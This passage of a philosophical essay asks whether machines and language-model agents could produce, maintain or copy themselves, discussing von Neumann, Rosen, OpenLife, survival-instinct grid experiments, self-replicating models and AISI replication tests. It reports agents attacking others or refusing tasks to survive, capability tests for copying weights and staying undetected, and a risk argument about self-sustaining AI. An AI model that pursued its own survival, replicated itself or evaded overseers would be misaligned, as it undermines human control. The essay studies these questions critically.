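She concludes that an autonomous agent need not itself be alive. She may be right, but her examples are weak evidence because, as she says, living people are responsible for meeting the conditions in each one. She leaves open whether a wholly artificial system could meet them. A group of language models exchanging messages would be a better test of Luhmann's idea, since it would have no living members. Researchers would have to find out whether the messages helped to keep the group going or merely followed one another on computers that people maintained.

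### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether a language model corrects its mistakes without help, how far ahead it plans, and whether it responds to the value of an outcome or only repeats a habit. Psychologists test the last of these in animals by devaluing an outcome. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less before it could have learned that pressing now brings bad food, it is responding to the value of the outcome. Researchers could try something similar with a language model by telling it, halfway through a task, that nobody needs the result any more, without telling it to stop.

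Other disagreements are mostly about the word "agent". Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models with the right additions may already be autonomous agents, if an autonomous agent is just an automatic system that efficiently completes a series of tasks. They also grant that denying such models agency is difficult if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. An engineer and an enactivist could agree about everything the warehouse robot does and how it works, and disagree only about whether to call it an agent. Dung allows for this by leaving open whether his five dimensions describe the real nature of agency or are only useful for comparing systems.

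Redefining the word "agent", or no longer using it, would not settle whether a system can fail by a standard of its own when its existence does not depend on the result. Butlin's account suggests that when the Go program loses, it has failed to get what it learned to pursue. For those who tie norms to survival, only the people who wanted it to win have lost anything. More data about how the program plays would not resolve this disagreement either.

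## Could a machine produce itself?

People make and repair the hardware of the warehouse robot, the Go program and the language model, but engineers could build a machine that makes its own parts. Such a machine would be a test case even for those who think that only self-producing systems act.

### Von Neumann's automaton

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined about a dozen kinds of simple parts floating in large numbers in a reservoir, and asked whether a machine made from these parts could assemble others exactly like it.

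There seem to be two obstacles. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, so each generation should be simpler than the last. And a machine that works from a plan of itself seems to need a plan that includes a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's design avoids both with four components:

- *The constructor, $A$,* follows an instruction and builds whatever machine the instruction describes.
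- *The copier, $B$,* duplicates an instruction without following it.
- *The controller, $C$,* first has $A$ build the new machine, then has $B$ copy the instruction. It puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
- *The description, $I_D$,* is an instruction that describes $A$, $B$ and $C$ together, which von Neumann calls $D$.

When someone puts $I_D$ into $D$, the constructor builds a second $D$, and the copier supplies it with a second $I_D$:

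$$D + I_D \;\longrightarrow\; (D + I_D) + (D + I_D)$$

The description covers only $D$, so it doesn't have to contain itself. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains, the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to duplicate. Cells do something similar with DNA, whose structure nobody knew in 1948. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, though he thought a real gene probably contains only general cues.

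He also considered a longer description that covers $D$ and another machine $F$. The automaton then builds a copy of itself and an $F$. A car factory of this kind would make cars and replicate itself, but it still wouldn't produce itself in Maturana and Varela's sense.

Von Neumann wanted to find the level of complexity above which machines can build others at least as complicated as themselves and pass on changes in their descriptions. According to lecture notes from Binghamton University, he considered replication itself trivial, since even crystals do it.

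Copying oneself is different from continually remaking oneself. Suppose the constructor's arm wears out after 100 builds. The automaton makes 100 copies and stops. Its descendants carry on, but no machine in the line has ever replaced one of its own parts, whereas a cell does so constantly.

To repair itself, the automaton could build a new arm from the relevant part of its description, but it has no way to detect that the old arm is failing or to fit the new one. In the discussion after the lecture, von Neumann said that almost every well-planned machine can correct some of its own errors, and that engineers can always add a second machine to monitor the first. But then nothing monitors the second machine, and adding a third would leave that one unmonitored.

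The automaton also takes its elementary parts ready-made from the reservoir. Von Neumann pointed out that the list of elementary parts can be as long or as short as one likes. If the list includes wire and magnets but not motors, for example, the automaton has to make its own motors. So whether a machine "makes its own parts" depends partly on what counts as a part.

### A robot that orders its own spare parts

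In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that engineers could build an autopoietic AI system using fairly standard methods. He describes a robot that repairs itself but does not copy itself. He is answering people such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubt that AI could be conscious partly because AI systems are not autopoietic. Schwitzgebel himself sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis.

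His imaginary robot runs on solar power and moves towards the light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so without power it falls apart. When it detects a fault in a part, such as its left leg, it orders a replacement, scans the delivery to check that it fits, releases the damaged part and installs the new one. It has three processors, so if one fails, the other two can eject it and keep going until a new one arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light through cracks, and the robot replaces the broken pieces. Some deliveries are fakes that would ruin the robot if it installed them, so it has to spot and reject them.

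Under the production clause of Maturana and Varela's definition, a system's components must continually regenerate the network that produced them. On a strict reading, the robot fails this condition. Its components do regenerate the network that detects faults, orders parts and fits them, but a factory produced the leg, and nothing the robot does maintains the factory's machines.

Schwitzgebel replies that humans also depend on things made elsewhere, including vitamins and amino acids that our bodies cannot make, and that we sometimes order these online. He is right that no sensible definition could require a system to make everything it uses. But to build muscle, the body has to link amino acids into proteins itself. Vitamins suit his argument better, because some of them need little alteration before they help enzymes work, but the body still has to make those enzymes. The robot receives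 a complete, working leg, which is more like a replacement hip than like food.

He also suggests that the leg could arrive in three pieces for the robot to join. The robot would then make its leg in the same sense that von Neumann's automaton makes a constructor. One could extend the example until the robot wound its own motors and cast its own joints. At some stage it would be unreasonable to deny that it made its parts. Maturana and Varela allow no degrees of autopoiesis, so they would have to say exactly where that stage was.

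The word "continually" is less of a problem. Schwitzgebel sees no reason why replacing parts when necessary shouldn't be enough, and the example of dormant spores suggests he is right. For anyone who disagrees, he imagines a robot in an acidic environment that constantly corrodes its shell. Fine tubes in the shell release lacquer from a refillable bag to renew the coating.

The lacquer also helps the robot meet the boundary clause, because the robot now forms its own surface from a raw material. But a cell's metabolism stops if the cell loses its membrane, whereas the robot could run without its shell until dirt or rain got in. The robot's electromagnets are more like a membrane in this respect, because if they fail there is no longer a robot to make repairs.

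Schwitzgebel adds that one could make a case that his desktop computer is autopoietic, since it draws power, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes prompts him to replace its hardware. This argument is too broad, because a car with a warning light also prompts its owner to take it to a garage, and that doesn't make the car autopoietic. Schwitzgebel's robot is better described as maintaining itself very thoroughly.

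### Robots that absorb other robots

Engineers at Columbia University have built simple robots that pick up new parts for themselves. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in July 2025) sets two conditions for robot metabolism. A robot must grow by its own physical abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components. It may take in only energy and robot parts from outside, with no new types of component.

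Their robots consist of bars called Truss Links. Each bar is 28 centimetres long and can stretch to 43. It contains two motors, batteries and a small controller that receives commands over Wi-Fi. The magnet at each end turns freely to line up with other magnets, so the bars can join at many different angles. Six separate links started at the top of a sloping, carpeted track, with a seventh waiting further down, and they combined in stages:

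| Shape | Links | What the shape can do |
|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | Crawl forwards and backwards |
| Triangle or three-pointed star | 3 | Steer around obstacles |
| Diamond with a tail | 6 | Get down a small ledge and fold itself up |
| Tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) | 6 | Topple over onto obstacles |
| Tetrahedron with a walking stick | 7 | Travel about two thirds faster down a 10-degree slope than without the stick |

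The robots could also recover from some kinds of damage. When they crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart, they sometimes reassembled, though several attempts failed and some links rolled away. In another test, a tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. Each link is programmed to let go when its battery runs low. The tetrahedron latched on to a spare link, shed the "dead" one, toppled twice to get into position and picked up the spare. A tetrahedron could also help other tetrahedra form by reaching through a slot in a platform and lifting a flat arrangement of links so that the links could close up. This worked in three of the last ten attempts.

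The robots still relied on a great deal of outside help. People built the links, each from more than $200 worth of materials, and supplied them with charged batteries. The slope, the ledge and an obstacle to lean on helped the robots change shape. The researchers kept adjusting the track over 37 attempts at folding the diamond into a tetrahedron. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

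A person at a keyboard also controlled the links in every physical experiment, either directly or by starting scripted movements. To find out what might happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. A diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of them, but a tetrahedron formed in none. They argue that a tetrahedron would have formed eventually, so the links could "grow" even by moving at random. They may be right, but the chance of this happening could still be far too small to matter.

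"Metabolism" is a rather strong word for this process. A cell breaks its food down and builds something different from it, but a link is the same bar before and after a robot absorbs it. The robot can replace a link but cannot repair or make one. It therefore meets the production clause no better than Schwitzgebel's robot, which at least decides for itself when to order a leg.

The two conditions allow a person to control the robot from a keyboard, because an operator gives it no physical help. This is a large exception for the question of agency, since people do most of the steering for the truss robot, even though it replaces its own parts. The warehouse robot steers itself but needs people to repair it. Progress towards self-maintaining bodies therefore need not be progress towards agency. Wyder and colleagues plan to combine self-maintenance with self-steering by adding sensors and training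 controllers with reinforcement learning.

### Soft robots with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start with norms instead of parts. They note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals these are. They propose that an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. Organisms pursue this goal through homeostasis, which keeps the body's condition within the limits that life requires.

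Man and Damasio propose machines that do something similar, with bodies made of soft materials full of sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a paper cut would do little harm to a metal robot, but a soft robot could detect a cut that threatened what lay under its skin and start a repair. Learning methods would connect such internal signals with what the robot saw and heard, so it could work out which situations were dangerous. Man and Damasio expect that the robot would then discover its basic goals and values "organically", without a designer specifying each one.

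The softness matters because it makes the robot's condition depend on what the robot does. A robot that people always keep charged, warm and intact has no use for signals about its own state. Man and Damasio think a vulnerable robot might develop something equivalent to feelings. That is a much bolder claim, and it has little to do with who makes the robot's parts.

Man and Damasio's robot is only a proposal, and it would maintain itself without producing itself. Someone else would manufacture its soft skin and sensors. A designer would also have to give it the goal of staying within its limits, so any goals it discovered would be ways of pursuing that one. Organisms get their basic goals from outside too, so this isn't a strong objection. The robot would have much of what Di Paolo means by adaptivity, the detection and correction of harmful trends, without being autopoietic.

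### Rosen's loop

All these machines depend on something outside them to make their parts. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that this dependence distinguishes machines from organisms. He used Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever makes a thing, such as the carpenter who makes a table. A system is closed to efficient causation if everything that makes its parts is made within the system, though food and energy can still come from outside.

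Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis (2003), in *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems*, explain how Rosen arrived at this idea. He began with a cell's metabolism, $f$, which turns a set of materials $A$ into a set of products $B$. The enzymes that do this wear out, so something has to renew them. Rosen called this repair, $\Phi$, although it amounts to making new enzymes. Whatever carries out the repair also wears out, and so does whatever repairs that. Von Neumann met the same regress with his watching machines.

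Rosen's solution was to bend the chain into a loop. For an input $a$ and a product $b$,

$$f(a) = b, \qquad \Phi(b) = f, \qquad \beta(f) = \Phi.$$

Metabolism makes products, repair uses the products to renew metabolism, and a third process, $\beta$, uses metabolism to renew repair. Rosen argued that no fourth process is needed to make $\beta$, because the product $b$, which metabolism already makes, can serve as $\beta$. So nothing outside the system has to make any of these processes.

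This last step requires that different repair processes never produce the same metabolism from the same product. If only one possible $\Phi$ turns $b$ into $f$, then $b$ and $f$ together determine which $\Phi$ the system has. Letelier and colleagues acknowledge that this condition seldom holds in mathematics.

Determining a thing is different from making it. A footprint may determine which shoe made it, but it doesn't make the shoe. In *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017), Siekmann argues that closure does not follow from Rosen's construction. He regards it as a hypothesis that biologists should test by modelling particular organisms.

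### Can a program close the loop?

Rosen also claimed that no Turing machine could simulate a system with this kind of closure. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Letelier and colleagues argue that every autopoietic system has Rosen's closure, though the reverse isn't true because his equations don't include a boundary. If Rosen was right, it follows that no Turing machine can simulate an autopoietic system either.

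The reasoning behind the claim is that a program works through a sequence of steps from a given starting point, but in Rosen's loop each process needs another to have made it already, so there seems to be nowhere to start. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, say that people have often misunderstood the claim, partly because Rosen's views changed. They say it is based on the difficulty of representing self-reference with a model that does one thing at a time.

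But a simulation, like a new cell, does not have to start from nothing. A programmer can begin with all the parts present and calculate what each does next, as Egbert and colleagues did with the self-producing catalyst in their simulated bacterium. Someone who accepts Rosen's claim has to explain what such a model leaves out.

Letelier and colleagues instead support their view by citing a failure in an early computer model of autopoiesis. The model, from 1974, seemed to show a boundary that kept renewing itself. When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt it in 1997, they found that the original program had relied on an undocumented rule that stopped some of the links from bonding. This is weak support, because we can infer little from one faulty program about what other programs could do.

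Other critics reject the proof itself. According to *Integral Biomathics*, they argue that Rosen's definition of a machine does not match any realistic account of artificial life. López-Díaz and colleagues defend more of his reasoning. They accept that a single automaton cannot represent an organism, but argue that several automata exchanging information could. In their model, each catalyst is a process that counts its uses and "dies" after a fixed number. But one ordinary computer can simulate a finite group of ordinary automata by taking their steps in turn, so the model seems to count against Rosen's claim unless the communication adds something that no computer can calculate.

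*The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* presents a program in which a fixed set of evaluators score incoming signals, compare their scores with the group's average and adjust accordingly. The signals cancel out of the adjustments, so what the program learns depends only on its own earlier state, the evaluators' fixed abilities and a random choice of topics. Connor and Defant, who designed the program, call this process closed and self-referential. But the process only updates a table of numbers and does not make the evaluators or the rule for updating. Jaeger raises the same objection to self-producing programs in general.

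### Programs and physical machines

Even if Rosen was right about programs, that would not rule out building a self-producing machine, because a machine is more than the program that controls it. People can light real fires even though a simulated fire burns nothing. Similarly, a robot that smelted metal and shaped it into new arms would be making arms, whether or not a computer could simulate everything about the robot.

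Rosen's contrast between organisms and machines also relies on how people build machines now. Letelier and colleagues observe that someone or something outside an artifact produces each of its components, from a line of code to a wooden handle. That is true of existing artifacts, but it doesn't rule out one that produces its own components after it is built. *Integral Biomathics* quotes Rosen himself as writing that inanimate systems can show any property an organism has.

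Von Neumann's automaton suggests how such a machine might work. If engineers built two of them side by side, each able to find and replace the other's worn parts, each constructor could renew the other machine's arms, copier and controller, and each copier could renew a fading description. The pair would then produce everything that makes or replaces its parts. Closure would hold at the level of the parts in the reservoir, but not below it, because neither machine makes the elementary parts. López-Díaz and colleagues report that von Neumann's constructor can be described using the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's later version of Rosen's model.

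The practical obstacles are enormous. A robot that made its own computer chips would need something like a chip factory, and would then have to maintain the factory. It may be easier to start, as cells do, with small molecules that react on their own. The result might not look much like what people now call a machine, but Rosen's argument does not rule it out.

People who think that computation cannot produce a mind often accept that a non-biological system could have one. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that consciousness depends on a physical organization grounded in metabolism, and that running a program is never enough. They think adding cameras and motors doesn't help, because the program still only handles numbers. But they accept that an artificial system with the right physical organization might be conscious. Their argument is about consciousness, so it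 doesn't settle what a self-producing machine could do.

### Agency or only independence?

In a statement from Columbia Engineering, Wyder says that true autonomy requires robots to sustain themselves physically as well as think for themselves. Autonomy here means self-sufficiency, which is different from the capacity to act.

Imagine two warehouse robots with the same software. Technicians make and fit all the parts of one, while the other shapes its own parts from scrap, using tools it also maintains. Both carry shelves, and if a box blocks the aisle, both go around it for the same reason. If the technicians quit, the first robot will eventually break down, while the second will carry on. Self-production has made the second robot independent of the technicians, but it's hard to see how it has changed what happens when the robot goes around the box.

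Someone who ties agency to self-production can reply that the self-making robot now has a norm of its own, because its parts depend on one another and it can fail to keep them going. This is reasonable, but the norm applies only to some of what the robot does. Finding scrap and mending an arm help to maintain the robot, while carrying shelves does not. Barandiaran and colleagues allow a system to be an agent in one interaction and not in another. So even on their account, the robot might act when it looks for scrap but not when it carries shelves.

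Carrying shelves could come to matter to a robot in another way. Suppose the technicians repair only robots that deliver enough shelves, and a robot they service tracks its deliveries and works longer when it falls behind. Its work then helps keep it running, and it regulates that work accordingly, although it has never made any of its own parts.

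## Can software agents pay for and copy themselves?

A computer program that has to earn the money for its own computing is the closest existing thing to a robot whose repairs depend on its deliveries. Researchers have recently built several of these programs using language models with tools, and given them budgets that can run out.

A program could help keep itself going in three ways. It could earn enough money to pay for the computing it uses, copy its weights (a model's parameters) onto another computer, or make the chips and power supplies it runs on. Only making hardware would amount to producing the physical system, but earning money and copying weights also affect how much the program's survival depends on what it does.

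### Breaking even

An agent pays for itself when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its running costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

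Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and another system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would earn slightly more than it cost to run. But the figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

Qu and colleagues find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long under realistic conditions. In a 2025 test on freelance jobs such as 3D modelling and architectural design, a state-of-the-art agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Newer agents may well do better, but a high success rate wouldn't show that they can support themselves, because an agent can finish a job and still spend more on computing than the client pays.

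### Six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026, giving them no task except, in effect, to keep going. Two agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used a smaller Gemma model on a local computer.

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software around it has to provide continuity. In OpenLife, a timer wakes each agent at intervals. The agent receives text files that describe who it is and how it should act, which it wrote in earlier sessions and can revise. Other programs store its experiences as a network of linked statements, suggest things it could do now, and assess how its recent actions turned out. Every call to the model reduces the agent's budget, and the researchers count an agent as dead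 when its budget runs out.

People set up accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for, but did not direct the agents' daily activity. The agents wrote essays, posted on social media and built websites, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

Early on, most of the daily budget went on waking agents up and putting them back to sleep. The timer woke an agent every five minutes, even at night, and each waking cost a few cents. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. So at first people did the detecting and correcting that Di Paolo calls adaptivity, and the agents could take over some of it only later.

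The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept the agents running with a basic income of $15 a day. On day 79, the agent called sami published a short book of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, enough to pay for eight hours at $15 a day. The $5 was the first money any agent had earned without a task from the researchers.

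Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents' software, which was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and partly to the phone checks and CAPTCHAs that stop an agent from opening online accounts for itself. They add that a language model can be good at solving a problem someone gives it but much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep itself running. This failure is more interesting than the lack of income, because much of what organisms do is find out what they need.

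The run continued after the period that the researchers analysed. In *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself*, a post on sami's own blog, samiopenlife gives the running time as 117 days by 14 July. *OpenLife* also quotes sami's comment that the book sale had "connected" writing and surviving for the first time. Such comments are weak evidence of what goes on inside an agent. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper on groups of language-model agents as artificial life, warns that agents' reports about themselves can be deceptive or incomplete.

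### Why the agents became more active

The researchers classified about 10,500 chat messages as either reactions or spontaneous. A message counted as a reaction if a person or another agent had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first nearly all the messages were reactions, but later most were spontaneous.

The agents' apparent growth in independence coincided with a change in their instructions. The platform on which Masumori and colleagues built OpenLife came with a default instruction that the agent had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. Another default instruction encouraged agents to stay silent when idle. In late April the researchers removed both and told the agents that they were artificial life in the real world. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. The researchers say that the new instructions plausibly caused much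 of the rise, and that they cannot separate this effect from anything that emerged without prompting.

Some of the agents' remarks about survival may repeat what they had read, since they could learn about the project online and several of them discussed it. The measure also counts a post as spontaneous as long as the chat has been quiet for 15 minutes, even if a timer woke the agent and it posted because its instructions describe it as alive.

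A better test would give two groups of agents the same instructions but let only one group's budget run out. If both groups were equally active, the threat of running out would not explain the activity. After the basic income began, the agents wrote less in total, but the share that was spontaneous stayed high. This weakly suggests that the threat does not explain the activity, though the researchers were also changing other parts of the system.

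The agents' self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart, although their conversation did not. Masumori and colleagues call this individuation. Individuality, as Barandiaran and colleagues define it, requires a system to mark itself off through its own activity, and differences in writing style alone don't meet that requirement.

The text files come closer to self-production, since the instructions written in one session shape the later session that rewrites them. But the agents produce neither the language model that does the writing nor the computers that run it. The researchers describe their methods as partial steps towards a closed organization and say they claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis".

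### Agents under scarcity

An earlier simulation partly motivated OpenLife. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reaching a source added 50. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions included the rule that an agent would die if its energy fell below zero, but did not set survival as a goal.

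In the harshest version, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could only postpone its own death, although the agents could not know that no energy would appear. Some trials added a sentence to the instructions telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

In a separate experiment, an agent had instructions to fetch treasure from the north. The route was either safe or crossed poison that would soon kill the agent. On the safe route, GPT-4o-mini obeyed in half of the trials and every other model obeyed in all of them. The table shows the results for the other conditions.

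| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, "game" instructions | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

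These results give only mixed support to Masumori and Ikegami's interpretation that the models have survival instincts, which they think the models absorbed from human writing. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of the standard trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the authors class as larger models, walked into the poison every time.

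The sample also appears small, since all the percentages match six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

A model could refuse to cross the poison without putting survival before the task. The models that always obeyed had an average progress score of 6.7, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they presumably died on the way. Even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to cross if it expected to die before reaching it. The refusals could reflect instrumental self-preservation or a sensible judgement that the task was impossible.

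Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its aggression had reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. A simpler explanation is that the model continued the kind of story its instructions suggested. A person might also behave differently after learning that a danger was only simulated, so the change in behaviour is consistent with both explanations. But the danger was simulated in both versions. When an agent on the grid died, the program deleted an entry from a list and left the language model unchanged.

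### Copying a model

A program that can read the file containing its weights can copy it like any other file. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, credits earlier researchers with showing that a language-model agent can copy its weights. He points out that these copies are exact, so a line of copies has no variation and cannot evolve. He therefore looked for ways a model could reproduce with inherited differences.

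In Hintze's simplest design, a small language model memorizes a single text. The text is a program that builds a new model and trains it on the same text. An outside environment, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the program and prompts the new model to output the text. The text serves both as instructions and as something to copy, as in von Neumann's design. Errors in the model's output are mutations.

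The smallest version of the text was 1,791 bytes, about a page of prose. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 recitations were perfect, and none of the imperfect ones produced a working model. Hintze then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Each model could produce offspring until it used up a fixed amount of computing. In 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, so selection improved the replicators.

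Hintze also let models copy their own weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes built up. Twelve survived because a mutation disabled the instruction that caused mutations. From then on, every copy was exact and evolution stopped.

These models could do almost nothing except reproduce. Hintze then used a more realistic model, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, and trained it to recite a program that has the model generate a large amount of text and then trains a new model on that text. Running the program took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. The new model recited the program almost perfectly but kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

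He concludes that language models can meet a Darwinian definition of life, roughly as viruses do. He accepts that the models depend on machines and code they did not make, but replies that every organism needs outside help and that a virus uses its host's entire machinery. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the models can evolve. But it doesn't show that they produce themselves, because outside machinery runs the program, trains the new model and collects its output, while the parent model never renews any part of itself.

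### From a folder to the internet

Copying a file within a researcher's computer is much easier than moving to a new computer and staying there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests of the skills a model would need for the harder task, including obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy to run elsewhere, and keeping it running.

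The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at the later steps of installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

The tests simplify what a model would face outside a controlled setting, where it would also have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. If four steps each succeeded 60% of the time, independently, all four would succeed in about 13% of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to manage this under real conditions at the time, and it had no evidence that any had tried without prompting. Models have improved since then, so the scores are best read as a record of how fast these skills grew, and newer models may exceed them.

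Even a perfect success would be replication and not self-production, because people would still have built the computer and trained the model.

### Software parts and hardware

Some agents make parts of their own software. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent system that writes new abilities, checks them, installs them and passes them on to its copies. The system can also build a revised version of the program that runs it. Xie bases the system on von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller, and adds a language model that writes the new parts.

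At the level of software, this is closer to self-production than anything in OpenLife, where people or a separate agent under human oversight made many of the changes. Xie states that the system relies on outside resources to run its programs, store data and connect to a network. But the component that writes new parts does so by calling a remote language model, which the system does not build. The system therefore relies on something it did not produce for the most important step in making its parts, and Rosen thought this kind of dependence distinguished machines from organisms.

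None of these systems makes hardware. An agent with enough money could buy it, much as Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot orders a new leg. Buying hardware would be fairly impressive self-maintenance, but not self-production. A program that only earns its upkeep maintains itself in much the same way as a firm that pays its electricity bill.

### A norm or a rule about survival?

Masumori and colleagues say that OpenLife's budget makes persistence "normative", meaning that an agent's actions can be good or bad for its continued existence. But the researchers invented the rule that an agent with no money dies, and they changed it when none of the agents could cover its own costs.

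The designer's role is even clearer in other projects. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents solve problems to earn energy, the instructions give survival as the agent's main motivation. An agent that runs out of energy is switched off, but another agent can revive it with a donation. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that pays a fixed charge every cycle. If its account falls below a minimum, the ledger's rules block the next cycle. The paper compares this charge to metabolism because the agent cannot refuse to pay. But no one can exempt a bacterium from needing energy, whereas an earlier version of the agent ran without the charge while a patron paid its bills.

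A rule can matter to someone even if people designed it. Laws and contracts determine when a landlord may evict a tenant, but eviction is still bad for the tenant because she needed shelter before anyone wrote the lease. To make the same claim about a software agent, we would need to find something it loses when the rule takes effect.

OpenLife's agents had a little to lose. After about ten weeks, sami's memory contained a connected network of 2,690 statements and topics that no other agent shared. But this memory was stored in files that would remain if its budget ran out, so the researchers could presumably restart the agent a year later, like the robot in the cupboard. If the only copy were in rented storage that the provider would wipe when the rent stopped, the agent would be as precarious as the robot that keeps its only program in volatile memory.

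Although a lineage of software agents depends on copying, an agent that succeeds in copying itself has less at stake as an individual. Once a program has a hundred copies, very little depends on what any one of them does.

A lineage can fail by a standard that its designer did not choose. In one of Hintze's experiments, he selected the parents of each generation by how few resources they used to replicate. One mutant used very few because it hardly trained its offspring, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation. The mutant did very well under Hintze's selection rule, but it still ended the lineage, and he did not need to write a rule for that to happen.

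This is better evidence of a standard independent of the designer than a budget that researchers can top up. But it is not much like a norm that an agent follows, because none of the models detected that the lineage was failing or did anything about it. OpenLife's agents responded to a shrinking budget by saving, waiting and changing their plans, but the researchers decided what would happen when it reached zero.

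## Does self-production matter for AI risk and responsibility?

Unlike OpenLife's agents, a machine that made and repaired everything it needed would not depend on people to keep it running. Some AI safety researchers think this would make it a different kind of danger from other technology.

### Machines that need no human judgement

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for this view. She uses "autopoietic" more broadly than biologists do, to describe a system that maintains itself and expands, perhaps indefinitely, by using resources to get access to more resources. Such a system can become more complex, for instance through mutation and selection. It needs no other autopoietic system to keep it going, much like a self-sustaining economy.

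An economy of robots would be autopoietic in this sense if the robots could repair themselves, build new robots, gather resources and develop new technology. So would a group of people who could survive on an island for a long time and develop technology there. A car is not autopoietic, and neither is a moon base that needs supplies from Earth.

A sterile mule fits the biological definition of autopoiesis because it produces itself, but it doesn't fit Taylor's because it can't start a growing population. Taylor counts evolution as autopoietic, although it has nothing like the membrane that the biological definition calls for.

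Taylor is most concerned about what she calls a fully automated autopoietic cognitive system. Such a system starts from a computer program, includes intelligent thinking, and needs no human thought to keep going. She argues that building a good one would require solving extremely hard philosophical problems, because the system would have to work out for itself what the world is like and what is good. She compares it to an artificial planet where evolution runs very fast until intelligent aliens appear and form a civilization. We could not predict what the aliens would do and would have little reason to expect it to be good for us.

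A limited amount of human guidance would not remove the problem. Taylor also considers systems that get less than a million hours of human input, or about a year of full-time work by 500 people. If such a system did far more thinking than that, it would be working mostly on its own and consulting people only occasionally.

The internet extends what people do but cannot maintain itself. Taylor accepts that such technology could threaten humanity's existence, as nuclear weapons do, but she regards it as "just another technology". She compares it to a very big gun, which is dangerous but has no agency, and compares a fully automated autopoietic system to a gun "possessed by an alien soul".

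Whether a system makes its own parts matters less to this argument than whether it lacks human judgement, which is the source of the problem Taylor describes. She counts a system as fully automated even if it uses people for physical work, as long as it does not need them to think. A program that hired workers to build and repair its computers might therefore qualify. But a robot economy that made all its own parts and asked people to approve every plan would still have plenty of human guidance.

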